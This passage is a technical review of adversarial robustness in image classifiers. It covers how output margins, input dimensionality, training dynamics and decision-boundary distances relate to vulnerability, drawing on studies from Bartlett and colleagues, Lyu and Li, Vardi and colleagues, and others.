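Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this growth for a wide class of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, at initialization. To test it after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying pixels. The average l1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable, but their accuracy on unperturbed images did not change. Adversarial training weakened the trend and, when strong enough, removed it. If this scaling holds, the per-pixel change that a given output margin protects against is one eighth as large at 256 pixels a side as at 32.

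### Later findings on sensitivity

The enlarged images were an artificial test because copied pixels add no detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank high-resolution images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks, each at one resolution, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images. For the most robust network at each resolution, this change fell from the smallest size to the largest by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures.

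The direction agrees with the earlier work, but the rate varies. If output margins stay constant, the √d rule implies that the squared change per pixel falls by a factor of about 39, matching the growth in the number of pixels. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, it fell by a factor of about 8 on the food photographs and about 130 on the AI-generated pictures. The trend also depends on how the perturbation is measured. For the most robust networks, its total l2 length increased with resolution, because the number of pixels grew faster than the squared change per pixel shrank.

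Researchers still disagree about the cause. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the effect to the size of the initial weights. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, attribute it to the gap between the number of input values and the much smaller number of directions in which real data vary. For CIFAR-10, they estimate between 9 and about 32 such directions, compared with 3,072 input values. Training does little to remove the network's sensitivity to the other directions, because that sensitivity barely affects accuracy on unaltered images, but an adversary can exploit it. They prove that in two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence, the perturbation an adversary needs shrinks as this gap grows, whatever the initial weights. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the network design is mainly responsible.

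A more direct test is to reduce the sensitivity and see whether robustness improves. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained an ImageNet network on unperturbed images only, with a penalty on the l1 norm of its loss gradient. Under AutoAttack at an l-infinity size of 4/255, the network classified 51.6% of images correctly, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained network and none for an ordinarily trained one. The penalty worked much better when a smooth function replaced the ReLU. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 30.0% using the smooth function and 6.8% using the ReLU.

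Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared gradients between images, which is more relevant to the 2017 argument. In one adversarially trained network, the loss gradient had an average l1 norm of 11 on images that withstood a ten-step attack and 76 on images that did not. However, the network misclassified more than half of the second group even without an attack. The loss gradient also contains the factor 1 − p, which is larger when the network is unsure. The sevenfold difference is therefore partly due to the margins themselves and is not a clean measure of how much local sensitivity varies.

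### How much variation the argument can tolerate

The first-order estimate shows when a ranking by output margin is correct. Suppose that input A has a larger margin than input B. A is also further from the boundary if

s(A) / s(B) < m(A) / m(B)

If a network's local sensitivity differs by at most a factor of two between images, and two images' margins differ by more than that, the image with the smaller margin has the label that is easier to flip. If their margins are closer, the reverse may be true. The simplest condition for the 2017 argument is therefore that local sensitivity varies much less between inputs than their margins do.

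This makes the argument more plausible for extreme groups than for neighbours in the ranking. If one image has a margin of 0.05 and another has a margin of 10, the second would be closer to the boundary only if the network were more than 200 times as sensitive around it. An image with a margin very close to zero is near the boundary unless the network is almost flat around it. Bartlett and colleagues compared the lowest margins with high ones, where the argument is most likely to be right.

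How well the output margin indicates distance to the boundary also depends on how sensitivity changes with the margin. If sensitivity rises in exact proportion to the margin, every image is equally far from the boundary, so the margin gives no information about distance. If sensitivity falls as the margin grows, ranking images by margin also ranks them correctly by distance, however widely the sensitivities vary.

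Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a condition under which the ranking would hold. They hypothesize that the layers before the final one scale distances by a constant factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the decision boundary. An image twice as far from the boundary in pixel space would then be twice as far from it in the last hidden layer. The output margin is a good measure of distance in that layer if the final layer's weight vectors are equally far apart. The standard classification loss has no term that would keep the scaling factor the same for every image.

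## How output margins are distributed in trained networks

How well the output margin identifies vulnerable images depends partly on how much margins vary between images. Bartlett and colleagues plotted the margin distributions of several trained networks, though their aim was to explain why networks with enough weights to fit any labelling of their training images still generalise to new ones.

### Margins with true and random labels

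The experiments used AlexNet, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Training used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images, with a step size of 0.01. It used no weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or any other regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data. Every run used the same settings, so differences between the runs come from the data.

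In some runs, Bartlett and colleagues replaced the true labels with random ones. A network can learn random labels only by memorising them, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Yet the output margins on CIFAR-10 had much the same distribution with random labels as with true ones. The distributions separated only when the margins were divided by a measure of the network's scale, with random labels giving smaller normalised margins.

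Both networks were trained on the same images, so the separation comes from a single number for each network, its scale. The network with random labels needed a larger scale to reach similar margins. The experiment therefore compares how hard two sets of labels are to fit. It does not show which images within one dataset are the most vulnerable, because dividing every margin by the same number does not change their order.

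The other comparisons are consistent with the same interpretation. Normalised margins on MNIST, an easy dataset, were far larger than on CIFAR-10 with true labels, but slightly smaller when both datasets had random labels. Judging by the margins, CIFAR-100 with true labels looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, and this unregularised AlexNet did have a high test error on CIFAR-100.

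The product of the layers' spectral norms closely followed the gap between test and training error, but it kept growing after the gap had levelled off. The normalised margin distribution settled during training even though the weights kept growing. Weight decay did not visibly shift the distribution at any of the several strengths tried. One likely reason is that smaller weights reduce both the scores and the scale they are divided by.

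### Spectral complexity

The scale in these experiments comes from the paper's main theorem. Bartlett and colleagues call it the spectral complexity:

R = ( ∏ ρᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖σ ) · ( Σ ( ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖σ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The product and the sum both run over the layers i.

- ‖Aᵢ‖σ is the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix, and ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of its nonlinear function, which is 1 for a ReLU. The first bracket is therefore the usual upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.
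- Mᵢ is a fixed reference matrix. For AlexNet it is zero. For a residual network, whose layers add their input to their output, the identity matrix is a better choice, because R then grows only as the layers depart from passing their input through unchanged.
- The 2,1 norm adds up the l2 lengths of the incoming weights of every neuron in the layer. Divided by the spectral norm, it indicates how many neurons share the layer's weight. If Mᵢ is zero, the ratio is 1 for a layer in which only one neuron has any weights, and 100 for a layer that copies 100 inputs.

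For three ReLU layers that each have a spectral norm of 2 and a ratio of 5, the first factor is 2³ = 8, the second is about 26, and R is about 208. Doubling every weight multiplies the first factor by eight and does not change the ratios, so R grows eightfold. The network's scores also grow eightfold if it has no bias terms.

The published plots use an earlier version of the formula, with the sum of the absolute weights in place of the 2,1 norm. Bartlett and colleagues tried both and found a negligible difference. The normalised margin in the plots is

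m(x, y) / ( R · ‖X‖₂ / n )

where n is the number of images and ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squared l2 lengths.

### The generalisation bound

The theorem limits how often a network errs on new images from the same source as its training images. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

test error ≤ (share of training images with m ≤ γ) + Õ( ‖X‖₂ R ln W / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

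for every network and every threshold γ above zero. W is the largest width of any layer, counting the input, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose that 2% of training images have a margin of at most 1 and 10% have a margin of at most 2. Raising γ from 1 to 2 halves the complexity term but adds eight percentage points to the first term. The bound is low when most training images have margins that are large compared with the network's scale.

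Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the complexity of such networks. It contains the product of spectral norms but not the second factor of R, so that factor may be an artefact of how the upper bound was proved. Later bounds have kept the same trade-off. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still divides a spectral complexity by the margin, but replaces the usual assumption that all weights are equally sensitive with a matrix describing how changes in different weights affect the output. Its bounds are comparable to or tighter than the earlier ones.

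None of this limits adversarial error, because the theorem covers only images from the same distribution as the training set. An adversary picks an image after seeing the network and can pick one that this distribution would almost never produce. A network can misclassify only 1% of natural images and still have an adversarial example close to every natural image.

The theorem bounds only the share of new images whose output margin is zero or less. Extending the guarantee to attacks of l2 size ε would require a bound on the share whose margin is at most √2 · Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Even then, the Lipschitz constants computed for ordinary networks are too large for the guarantee to help.

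### Margins as predictors of generalisation

A bound can be far too high and still rank networks correctly, so researchers also test margin measures as predictors. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined how stable such predictors are when training changes slightly. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and recorded the path norm divided by the margin. The path norm measures scale by combining the products of weights along every path from input to output.

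With SGD plus momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew, and the version divided by the margin was about ten times lower. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the path norm dropped to around 0.1 and its trend became irregular. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised the measures again to between 100,000 and a million, and they then fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error was nearly the same in all three set-ups.

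The ratio also drifted after the network had fitted all its training images, downwards with SGD and upwards with Adam. Zhang and Louis suspect that Adam keeps inflating the scores after that point. They argue that a measure should change when the predictions change, but these measures changed by orders of magnitude when test error did not. This is their reply to the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimiser because optimisers select different solutions. Comparing the normalised margins of two networks therefore makes most sense when they were trained identically, as in the 2017 experiments.

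In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) compared many generalization measures on three kinds of convolutional network, using CIFAR-10 and versions of it with corrupted or perturbed images. Measures based on norms and margins gave mixed results as a group. In one test, they used each measure to pick, from a set of trained networks, the one expected to lose the least accuracy between the training images and the altered ones. They scored each choice from 0 for the best possible to 1 for the worst.

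Choosing at random scored 0.394 on average, and choosing by accuracy on held-out images scored 0.178, where lower is better. The norm of the gradient with respect to the input scored 0.135. The best score, 0.132, came from a measure of how much the loss rises when the weights change, but the intervals around these leading scores overlap. The gradient norm, which is related to local sensitivity, was among the best predictors of how well a network performs on altered images, although the alterations were not adversarial.

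### Does training enlarge the margin?

The 2017 bound is useful only for networks with large margins, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether SGD finds such networks. Researchers soon settled the question for linear classifiers. If some linear classifier fits all the training data, gradient descent on the standard loss turns the weights towards the direction with the largest possible margin per unit of weight length. In a linear classifier, the margin per unit of weight length is the distance to the boundary, so training pushes the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training images.

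*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended part of this result to deep networks. Its theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every score by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li divide the smallest output margin on the training set by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the list of all the network's weights and ‖θ‖ is its l2 length. Like dividing by the spectral complexity, this cancels any overall rescaling of the weights.

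The proof follows a smoothed version of this quantity,

log( 1 / loss ) / ‖θ‖^L, with loss = Σ e^(−m)

where the sum runs over the training images. Because e^(−m) shrinks so fast, the images with the smallest margins dominate the sum. For three images with margins of 5, 10 and 10, the first contributes almost 99% of the loss, and log(1/loss) is 4.99, nearly the smallest margin. Training therefore concentrates on the images that are closest to being wrong, as measured by score.

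A training step can lengthen the weight vector, change its direction, or both. Lengthening alone does not change the normalised margin. Lyu and Li prove that, once the loss is low enough for every training image to be correctly classified, the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever the weight vector changes direction. The weights grow without limit, the loss tends to zero, and the smoothed and exact margins converge.

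Training may still not find the largest possible margin. The weights approach a direction that meets the first-order (KKT) conditions for a maximum, but in a deep network many directions can meet them without being the best. The proof for ReLU networks also assumes infinitely small training steps on the whole dataset. Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) shows that the margin also grows in networks that are only nearly homogeneous, provided the training loss becomes small enough. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) analyses SGD, the method Bartlett and colleagues had asked about. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), earlier research showed that different steepest-descent methods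 maximise margins in different norms of the weights, at least in linear models.

Lyu and Li measured the effect on a convolutional network for MNIST. To speed up the process, they raised the learning rate as the loss fell and continued training far beyond any normal stopping point.

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Normalised margin (× 10⁻⁵) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 | 99.3% |
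| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 13.0 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 46.1 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁸² | 118 | 99.1% |

The smallest normalised margin grew by a factor of about 21, while test accuracy fell slightly. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the margin was only about 18 × 10⁻⁵ after 10,000 passes, which may be why the distributions that Bartlett and colleagues plotted seemed to stop changing.

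Robustness improved more slowly than the margin. Lyu and Li attacked the networks with l2 perturbations and found that robust accuracy on test images rose over the first four networks for perturbations larger than about 0.2. Between the fourth and fifth networks, the margin grew by a factor of 2.6, but robust accuracy improved little or not at all at some perturbation sizes. They suggest this is because the network's local Lipschitz constant also changes during training, so the margin and the steepness of the scores can grow together.

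### Large margins close to the decision boundary

In a network with a hidden layer, a larger normalised margin can mean a shorter boundary distance. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example with d training inputs. Input i has the value √d in position i and zero elsewhere. The first half belong to class +1 and the rest to class −1. Two networks each have one hidden neuron per training input. Each network adds the outputs of the neurons for class +1, subtracts those for class −1, and uses the sign of the result as the label.

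- In network A, neuron i computes ReLU( 2xᵢ/√d − 1 ).
- In network B, neuron i computes ReLU( xᵢ/√d ).

On every training input, the matching neuron outputs 1 and the others output 0, so both networks classify it correctly with an output margin of 1. Network B has a sum of squared weights of d + 1, compared with 2d + 4 for network A, so for large d its normalised margin is about twice as large.

But network B is much easier to attack. In network A, the neurons for the other inputs stay off until some value reaches √d/2, so flipping a label takes a change of at least that length. In network B, those neurons are exactly at their threshold. An adversary can add 4/√d to every position that belongs to the opposite class. Each of those d/2 neurons then outputs 4/d, so together they contribute 2 and move the network's output from 1 to −1. This change has length 2√2 for any d. With 3,072 input values,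 as in CIFAR-10, flipping a label in network A takes a change of at least 27.7, while a change of about 2.8 is enough in network B.

Vardi and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks trained on m nearly orthogonal inputs of length √d. They prove that if each class makes up a constant share of the inputs, any network that meets the KKT conditions, whatever its width, can be fooled by a single perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/m). Adding the perturbation to the training inputs of one class and subtracting it from those of the other flips every predicted label. A robust network exists for the same data, with the training inputs at distances proportional to √d from its decision boundary.

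The proof also shows that all the training inputs end up with exactly the same output margin, so ranking them by margin gives no information about which label is easiest to flip. Identical margins are an extreme case, but training came close to it in the paper's experiments. The networks trained on random inputs with between 100 and 1,000 dimensions until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, and at least 92% of the training inputs then had an output margin within 10% of the smallest one.

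The theorem requires fewer training inputs than dimensions, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions. In the experiments, the attack still worked with many more inputs than the theorem allows. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes this limit, allowing training sets much larger than d, for data in k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. It proves that the trained network classifies new points accurately, but that a single perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/k) changes the classification of almost all of them. Another two-layer network is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

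The reason is similar to the one in the two-network example. A robust network has one neuron per cluster, and only one of them is on near any given point, so the output responds to changes in one direction. The trained network's output responds to changes towards the centres of all k clusters, so an adversary can combine many small changes in these directions. The proof is for networks at the limit of training, but *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses gradient descent in a similar setting and finds the same loss of robustness, by a factor of about √k.

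These results depend on the network as well as the data. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version and proved that training on such clusters then gives a network that is both accurate and robust. Photographs are also not close to orthogonal to one another, and all these proofs cover only two-layer networks. The proofs still rule out the general claim that a larger normalised margin makes a network harder to attack.

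### Cross-entropy and unused directions

Even a linear classifier's decision boundary can end up too close to the training data if the constant term counts as one of the weights. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) studied this case for cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*. In this case, gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the length of the vector containing both the weights and the constant, which is not the same as maximising the distance to the boundary.

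The difference matters when the data do not vary in some directions. Suppose that every training point has the same value Δₖ along direction k. These values can't help to tell the classes apart, but training can use them as extra constants, and it puts weight on them because spreading the constant over several weights keeps the total length down. The boundary tilts as a result. If γ is the best achievable distance to the nearest training point, the distance after training is at most

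1 / √( 1/γ² + B² Σ Δₖ² )

where B is the constant term, with the weights scaled so that the closest scores from the two classes differ by 2. With γ = 1, B = 1 and ΣΔₖ² = 99, the boundary is at most 0.1 from the nearest point, a tenth of the best distance. An adversary can exploit the weight on directions in which the data never vary, much as in the explanation by Haldar and colleagues.

Nar and colleagues argue that the features in a neural network's last hidden layer often lie in a low-dimensional subspace. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. With gradient descent plus momentum, the 84-dimensional features of the training images lay in a two-dimensional subspace. With Adam or batch normalisation, 20 dimensions captured almost all the variation. When features are low-dimensional in this way, the final linear layer is likely to place its boundary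 close to them.

Large distances between features do not guarantee large distances between images, however. Nar and colleagues tested a loss based on differences between the features of opposite classes. For a linear classifier, this loss provably gives the largest possible distance to the boundary, but when they trained a whole network with it, the distances in input space stayed small. They attribute this partly to the earlier layers, whose Lipschitz constant the loss does not control.

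## How far inputs lie from the decision boundary

Robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is the fraction of images that are correctly classified and lie more than ε from the decision boundary. If researchers knew the exact distance for every correctly classified image, they could calculate robust accuracy at any perturbation size without running another attack. They could not do this from output margins alone.

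### From distances to robust accuracy

Suppose that a classifier labels nine of ten images correctly, and that their l2 distances are

0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0.

It misclassifies the tenth image, which is 0.7 from the boundary.

A graph of robust accuracy against perturbation size starts at 90%, the accuracy on unaltered images. The curve drops by ten percentage points at the distance of each of the nine correctly classified images, to 80% at 0.05, 70% at 0.1 and so on, until it reaches zero at 2.0. It does not drop at 0.7, the tenth image's distance, because that image is already misclassified. At the usual test size of 0.5, robust accuracy is 40%. Five of the drops come within the first 0.4 and the other four are spread over the next 1.6, so the curve falls steeply and then flattens into a long tail. Each drop marks one image's distance, so the curve contains the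 same information as the distances of the correctly classified images.

Small perturbations affect only the lower end of this distribution. An adversary limited to perturbations of size 0.15 can flip two of the nine correct labels, whether the furthest image is at 2.0 or at 20. The average distance is much more sensitive to the furthest image. Counting the misclassified image as zero, the average is 0.575, which equals the area under the curve. Moving the furthest image from 2.0 to 20 would raise it to 2.375 without changing the robust accuracy at any perturbation size below 2.0.

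### Minimum, average and median distance

Researchers often summarise these distances in one number, such as the minimum or the average. The support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead defines robustness as the average distance over all inputs.

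One example uses small square images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the images with vertical lines, and darker by a in the others. A linear classifier can label all the images correctly by adding up the pixel values and ignoring the line. With d pixels, every image is then √d · a from the boundary, which is only 0.1 for a 2-by-2 image with a = 0.05. No error-free linear classifier has a larger average distance. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line and also makes no errors, but the images are much farther from its boundary on average, so changing a label requires visibly altering the line.

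This average does not depend on the true labels. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary to cross, so it counts as perfectly robust. Robust accuracy avoids this problem.

Which of two networks looks more robust can also depend on whether we compare their minimum, median or average distances to the decision boundary. Here are two networks that classify the same five images correctly.

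| | Boundary distances | Minimum | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 0.02, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Network Q | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.74 |

Q has the larger minimum and average distance to the decision boundary, while P has the larger median. At perturbation size 0.05, robust accuracy is 100% for Q and 80% for P. At size 0.5, it is 20% for Q and still 80% for P. At size 1.0, it is still 20% for Q but 0% for P. The curves of robust accuracy against perturbation size cross twice, so no single number is enough to determine which network is more robust.

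Training can increase the minimum distance between inputs and the decision boundary while reducing the average. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The classifier can do this without training errors, and its distances can be calculated exactly. The minimum distance rose towards the largest possible value, as the theory of gradient descent predicts. The average fell sharply in the first few passes through the data and kept falling even after the training error had reached zero. Most of the digits ended up closer to the boundary than they were early in training.

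Wu and Yu saw the same pattern in three kinds of classifier trained on CIFAR-10, including a convolutional network. They conclude that the average distance to the boundary is a better guide to robustness than the minimum, although they note that the two need not conflict on every dataset. The minimum is also harder to interpret on CIFAR-10 because they give misclassified images negative distances. If a classifier makes any errors, the minimum is the distance of the image furthest on the wrong side of the boundary, not that of the correctly classified image nearest to it.

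For deep networks the distances are estimates, and the area rule can reveal errors in them. Wu and Yu report that an ordinarily trained convolutional network on MNIST had an average l2 distance of 1.01 and classified 87.52% of test images correctly under a 1,000-step attack of size 2.0. If both figures were right, the average distance would have to be at least 0.8752 × 2.0, or 1.75. Either figure could be wrong, because the distances come from an approximate lower bound and the attack may have missed adversarial examples. The error matters because the two measures disagree about which network is more robust. A second network, trained with a penalty that limits its Lipschitz constant, had a larger average distance (1.34) but a robust accuracy of only 26.96% at size 2.0.

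### Adversarial error at small sizes

For very small perturbations, the question is how densely images are packed next to the boundary. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured adversarial error, which is the accuracy that a network loses under an attack of size ε. They found that it grows approximately as

A · ε^B

with B between 0.9 and 1.3. When B is 1, doubling the perturbation doubles the error. The exponent was in this range for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for linear classifiers and deep ones, for adversarially trained networks, and even for a network that had memorised random labels.

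Cubuk and colleagues base their explanation on the class scores. Let Δ be the top class's lead over the runner-up, and suppose the attack reduces this lead at a constant rate G as the image moves. The label then flips when the attack reaches size Δ/G. Another class could overtake the top one sooner, but the runner-up did so in more than 95% of successful one-step attacks, even at sizes approaching 50 brightness steps. G differs between images, but they replace it with its average over the dataset. The adversarial error at size ε is then roughly the share of images with a lead below Gε.

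It remains to find how many leads are that small. Cubuk and colleagues treat the scores as independent random draws from one distribution. For the top score and the score ranked j-th to lie within a small gap Δ of each other, the j − 2 scores ranked between them must also fall inside the gap, and the probability of each doing so is proportional to Δ. The density of such gaps near zero is therefore proportional to Δ^(j−2). For the runner-up, j is 2 and no other score has to fit, so the density C is constant near zero. This gives

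adversarial error ≈ C · G · ε

If C is 0.04 per unit of score and the attack lowers the lead by 5 units of score per unit of distance, a perturbation of size 0.1 flips 2% of labels and one of size 0.2 flips 4%.

Near zero, the density of the measured leads was nearly constant on every dataset and network tested. On MNIST, the linear estimate using each image's own rate G closely matched the perturbation size at which the attack succeeded when that size was small. The estimate using the average rate still correlated strongly with that size.

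The law holds only for small perturbations. On ImageNet, the error followed it up to a perturbation size of about 0.2 brightness steps out of 255, by which point the networks had already lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 network, it held up to one brightness step, an eighth of the usual test size. At larger sizes, the error levels off. Adversarial training with a single-step attack helped against perturbations larger than 0.2 brightness steps but made no appreciable difference against smaller ones.

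The exponent B also depends on the attack. When the attack pushed images towards the class the network considered least likely, B was between 1.8 and 2.5. The formula for the gaps gives an exponent of j − 1 when the class ranked j-th overtakes the top one, so a value near 2 would fit the third-ranked class but not the last of ten, for which the formula gives 9.

Cubuk and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are common because many images have small leads, rather than because networks are deep or images have many pixels. The scaling law is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Error grows in proportion to ε whenever the boundary distances have a finite, nonzero density at zero, however much the sensitivity G varies between images. The law would therefore hold even if the output margin were a poor guide to which images lie closer to the boundary. The law also fixes only the exponent,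 while the number of labels that flip at a given ε depends on the coefficient, C · G, which reflects the sensitivity as well as the leads.

A network with smaller leads can even be less vulnerable than one with larger leads. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) analyses a simplified, exactly solvable model of a network's scores. In this model, scores that give high but imperfect training accuracy with small leads are less susceptible to adversarial perturbations than those that give almost perfect training accuracy.

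Small enough leads do imply small distances in one limited sense. Fawzi and colleagues use the condition that, for a two-class function f with its boundary at zero,

d(x) ≤ τ · |f(x)|^γ

for some constants τ and γ. According to earlier mathematical work that they cite, piecewise linear functions satisfy it with γ = 1, and ReLU networks are piecewise linear. As the lead shrinks to zero, the distance must therefore do so too. But if the network is nearly flat somewhere between an image and the boundary, τ may have to be so large that the inequality says nothing useful about margins of ordinary size.

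### The volume of the boundary

The proportionality also has a geometric explanation. The points within a small distance ε of a smooth surface form a layer whose volume is about 2ε times the area of the surface. If the inputs are spread evenly, a boundary with a larger area in the region of the data therefore has more inputs close enough for a small perturbation to move them across it.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, use this relation to compare the boundaries of trained networks. They draw 100,000 random points from small cubes around the training images and use the fast gradient sign method to estimate the share that lie very close to the boundary. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each pixel value could differ from the training image by up to 0.05, and a point counted as close if the attack reached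 the boundary within an l-infinity distance of 0.0025.

Researchers trained ten networks at each of several rates of dropout, from 0 to 0.5. Dropout switches off random neurons during training to prevent memorisation. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the share of points near the boundary was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The relation was less consistent for fully connected networks, which have no convolutional layers.

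Burfitt and colleagues did not compare the volume with robust accuracy, so this is evidence only about accuracy. The random points are also noisy copies of the images, and these copies can lie at quite different distances from the boundary than the images do. On MNIST, the share grew more than proportionally with ε, which Burfitt and colleagues attribute to the curvature of the boundary.

### Distances before and after adversarial training

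Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured distances from images to the decision boundary in many directions. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. For each image they searched for the shortest l2 perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, until they had 50 directions. They compared two network designs, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at an l2 size of 0.5.

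The accuracy figures for one pair of networks imply the following counts. The tenth direction is the tenth one the search found.

| l2 size | Ordinary training: images with the boundary within this distance | The same, in the tenth direction | Adversarial training: images with the boundary within this distance | The same, in the tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
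| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinarily trained network, an adversary using perturbations of the usual size, 0.5, can flip the label of any of the 100 images in at least ten perpendicular directions. Distance from the boundary affects which images are vulnerable only at much smaller sizes, such as 0.1, where about half of them are. The 2017 argument that low-margin inputs are more susceptible could be true of such a network, but at the usual size the high-margin inputs would be vulnerable too.

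Adversarial training moves the images away from the boundary and spreads out their distances from it. Five of the 100 images are still within 0.1 of the boundary, and three are more than 2.0 away. At the usual attack size of 0.5, 28 images are vulnerable and 72 are not, so a measure that ranked the images correctly would be useful.

All these distances are upper bounds, so the true number of vulnerable images at each perturbation size could be higher but not lower. The sample is small, and each CIFAR-10 network was trained only once, although five repetitions on MNIST gave similar results. Changing the network design had much less effect than changing the training method.

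The distances also depend on the dataset. With perturbations of l2 size 2.0, an ordinarily trained MNIST network classified 1.77% of digits correctly, about the same accuracy as the CIFAR-10 network at size 0.25. An adversarially trained MNIST network classified 68.99% correctly at size 2.0.

Paiton and colleagues also sampled random mixtures of the directions they had found. As they included more directions, the distance to the boundary increased smoothly and less than proportionally. The adversarial examples around an image thus belong to a large connected region, not to a few isolated spikes. The boundary is usually much further away in a random direction of the whole image space. The sampled distances leave out boundary points outside the permitted pixel range, which probably makes the boundary look closer on average than it is. They cover as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the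 ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

To measure curvature, the researchers used networks with a smooth function in place of the ReLU, and examined boundary points in ten directions around each of 50 images. Every boundary point had both positive curvature, where the boundary bends towards the image, and negative curvature, where it bends away. On average, the boundary of the ordinarily trained network bent away from the image, and adversarial training made it flatter. The boundary curved more in the directions found by the attack than in random ones. A plane therefore approximates the boundary better after adversarial training, and in random directions.

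### Distance by image frequency

The directions in which the boundary is close depend on the training data. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) showed this with artificial data in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. Their inputs had 100 dimensions, and the two classes differed along only one, with random noise in the other 99. The median distance to the trained network's boundary was 2.50 along the informative direction and 12.36 when the perturbation could use only the 99 noise directions.

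In photographs, nobody knows the informative directions in advance, so the researchers divided perturbations by frequency. A low-frequency pattern changes gradually across the image, and a high-frequency pattern alternates between neighbouring pixels. They used a version of DeepFool confined to one frequency band at a time. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in the low frequencies and far in the high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even.

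To test whether the data or the network design caused this pattern, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The pattern of distances largely reversed on MNIST and ImageNet, which suggests that the data caused it. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. Its boundary was much farther from the test images in those frequencies, and in the highest band 95% of the images were more than 5.05 away. On the original test images, it was only about three percentage points less accurate than a network trained on the full images. The network trained on the full images classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, so it had been relying on fine detail that the task hardly required.

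Adversarial training increased the distances to the decision boundary in all frequencies, but most in the high ones. This is surprising because the perturbations used in training were almost entirely low-frequency. Training on perturbed images therefore also affects distances in directions other than those of the perturbations.

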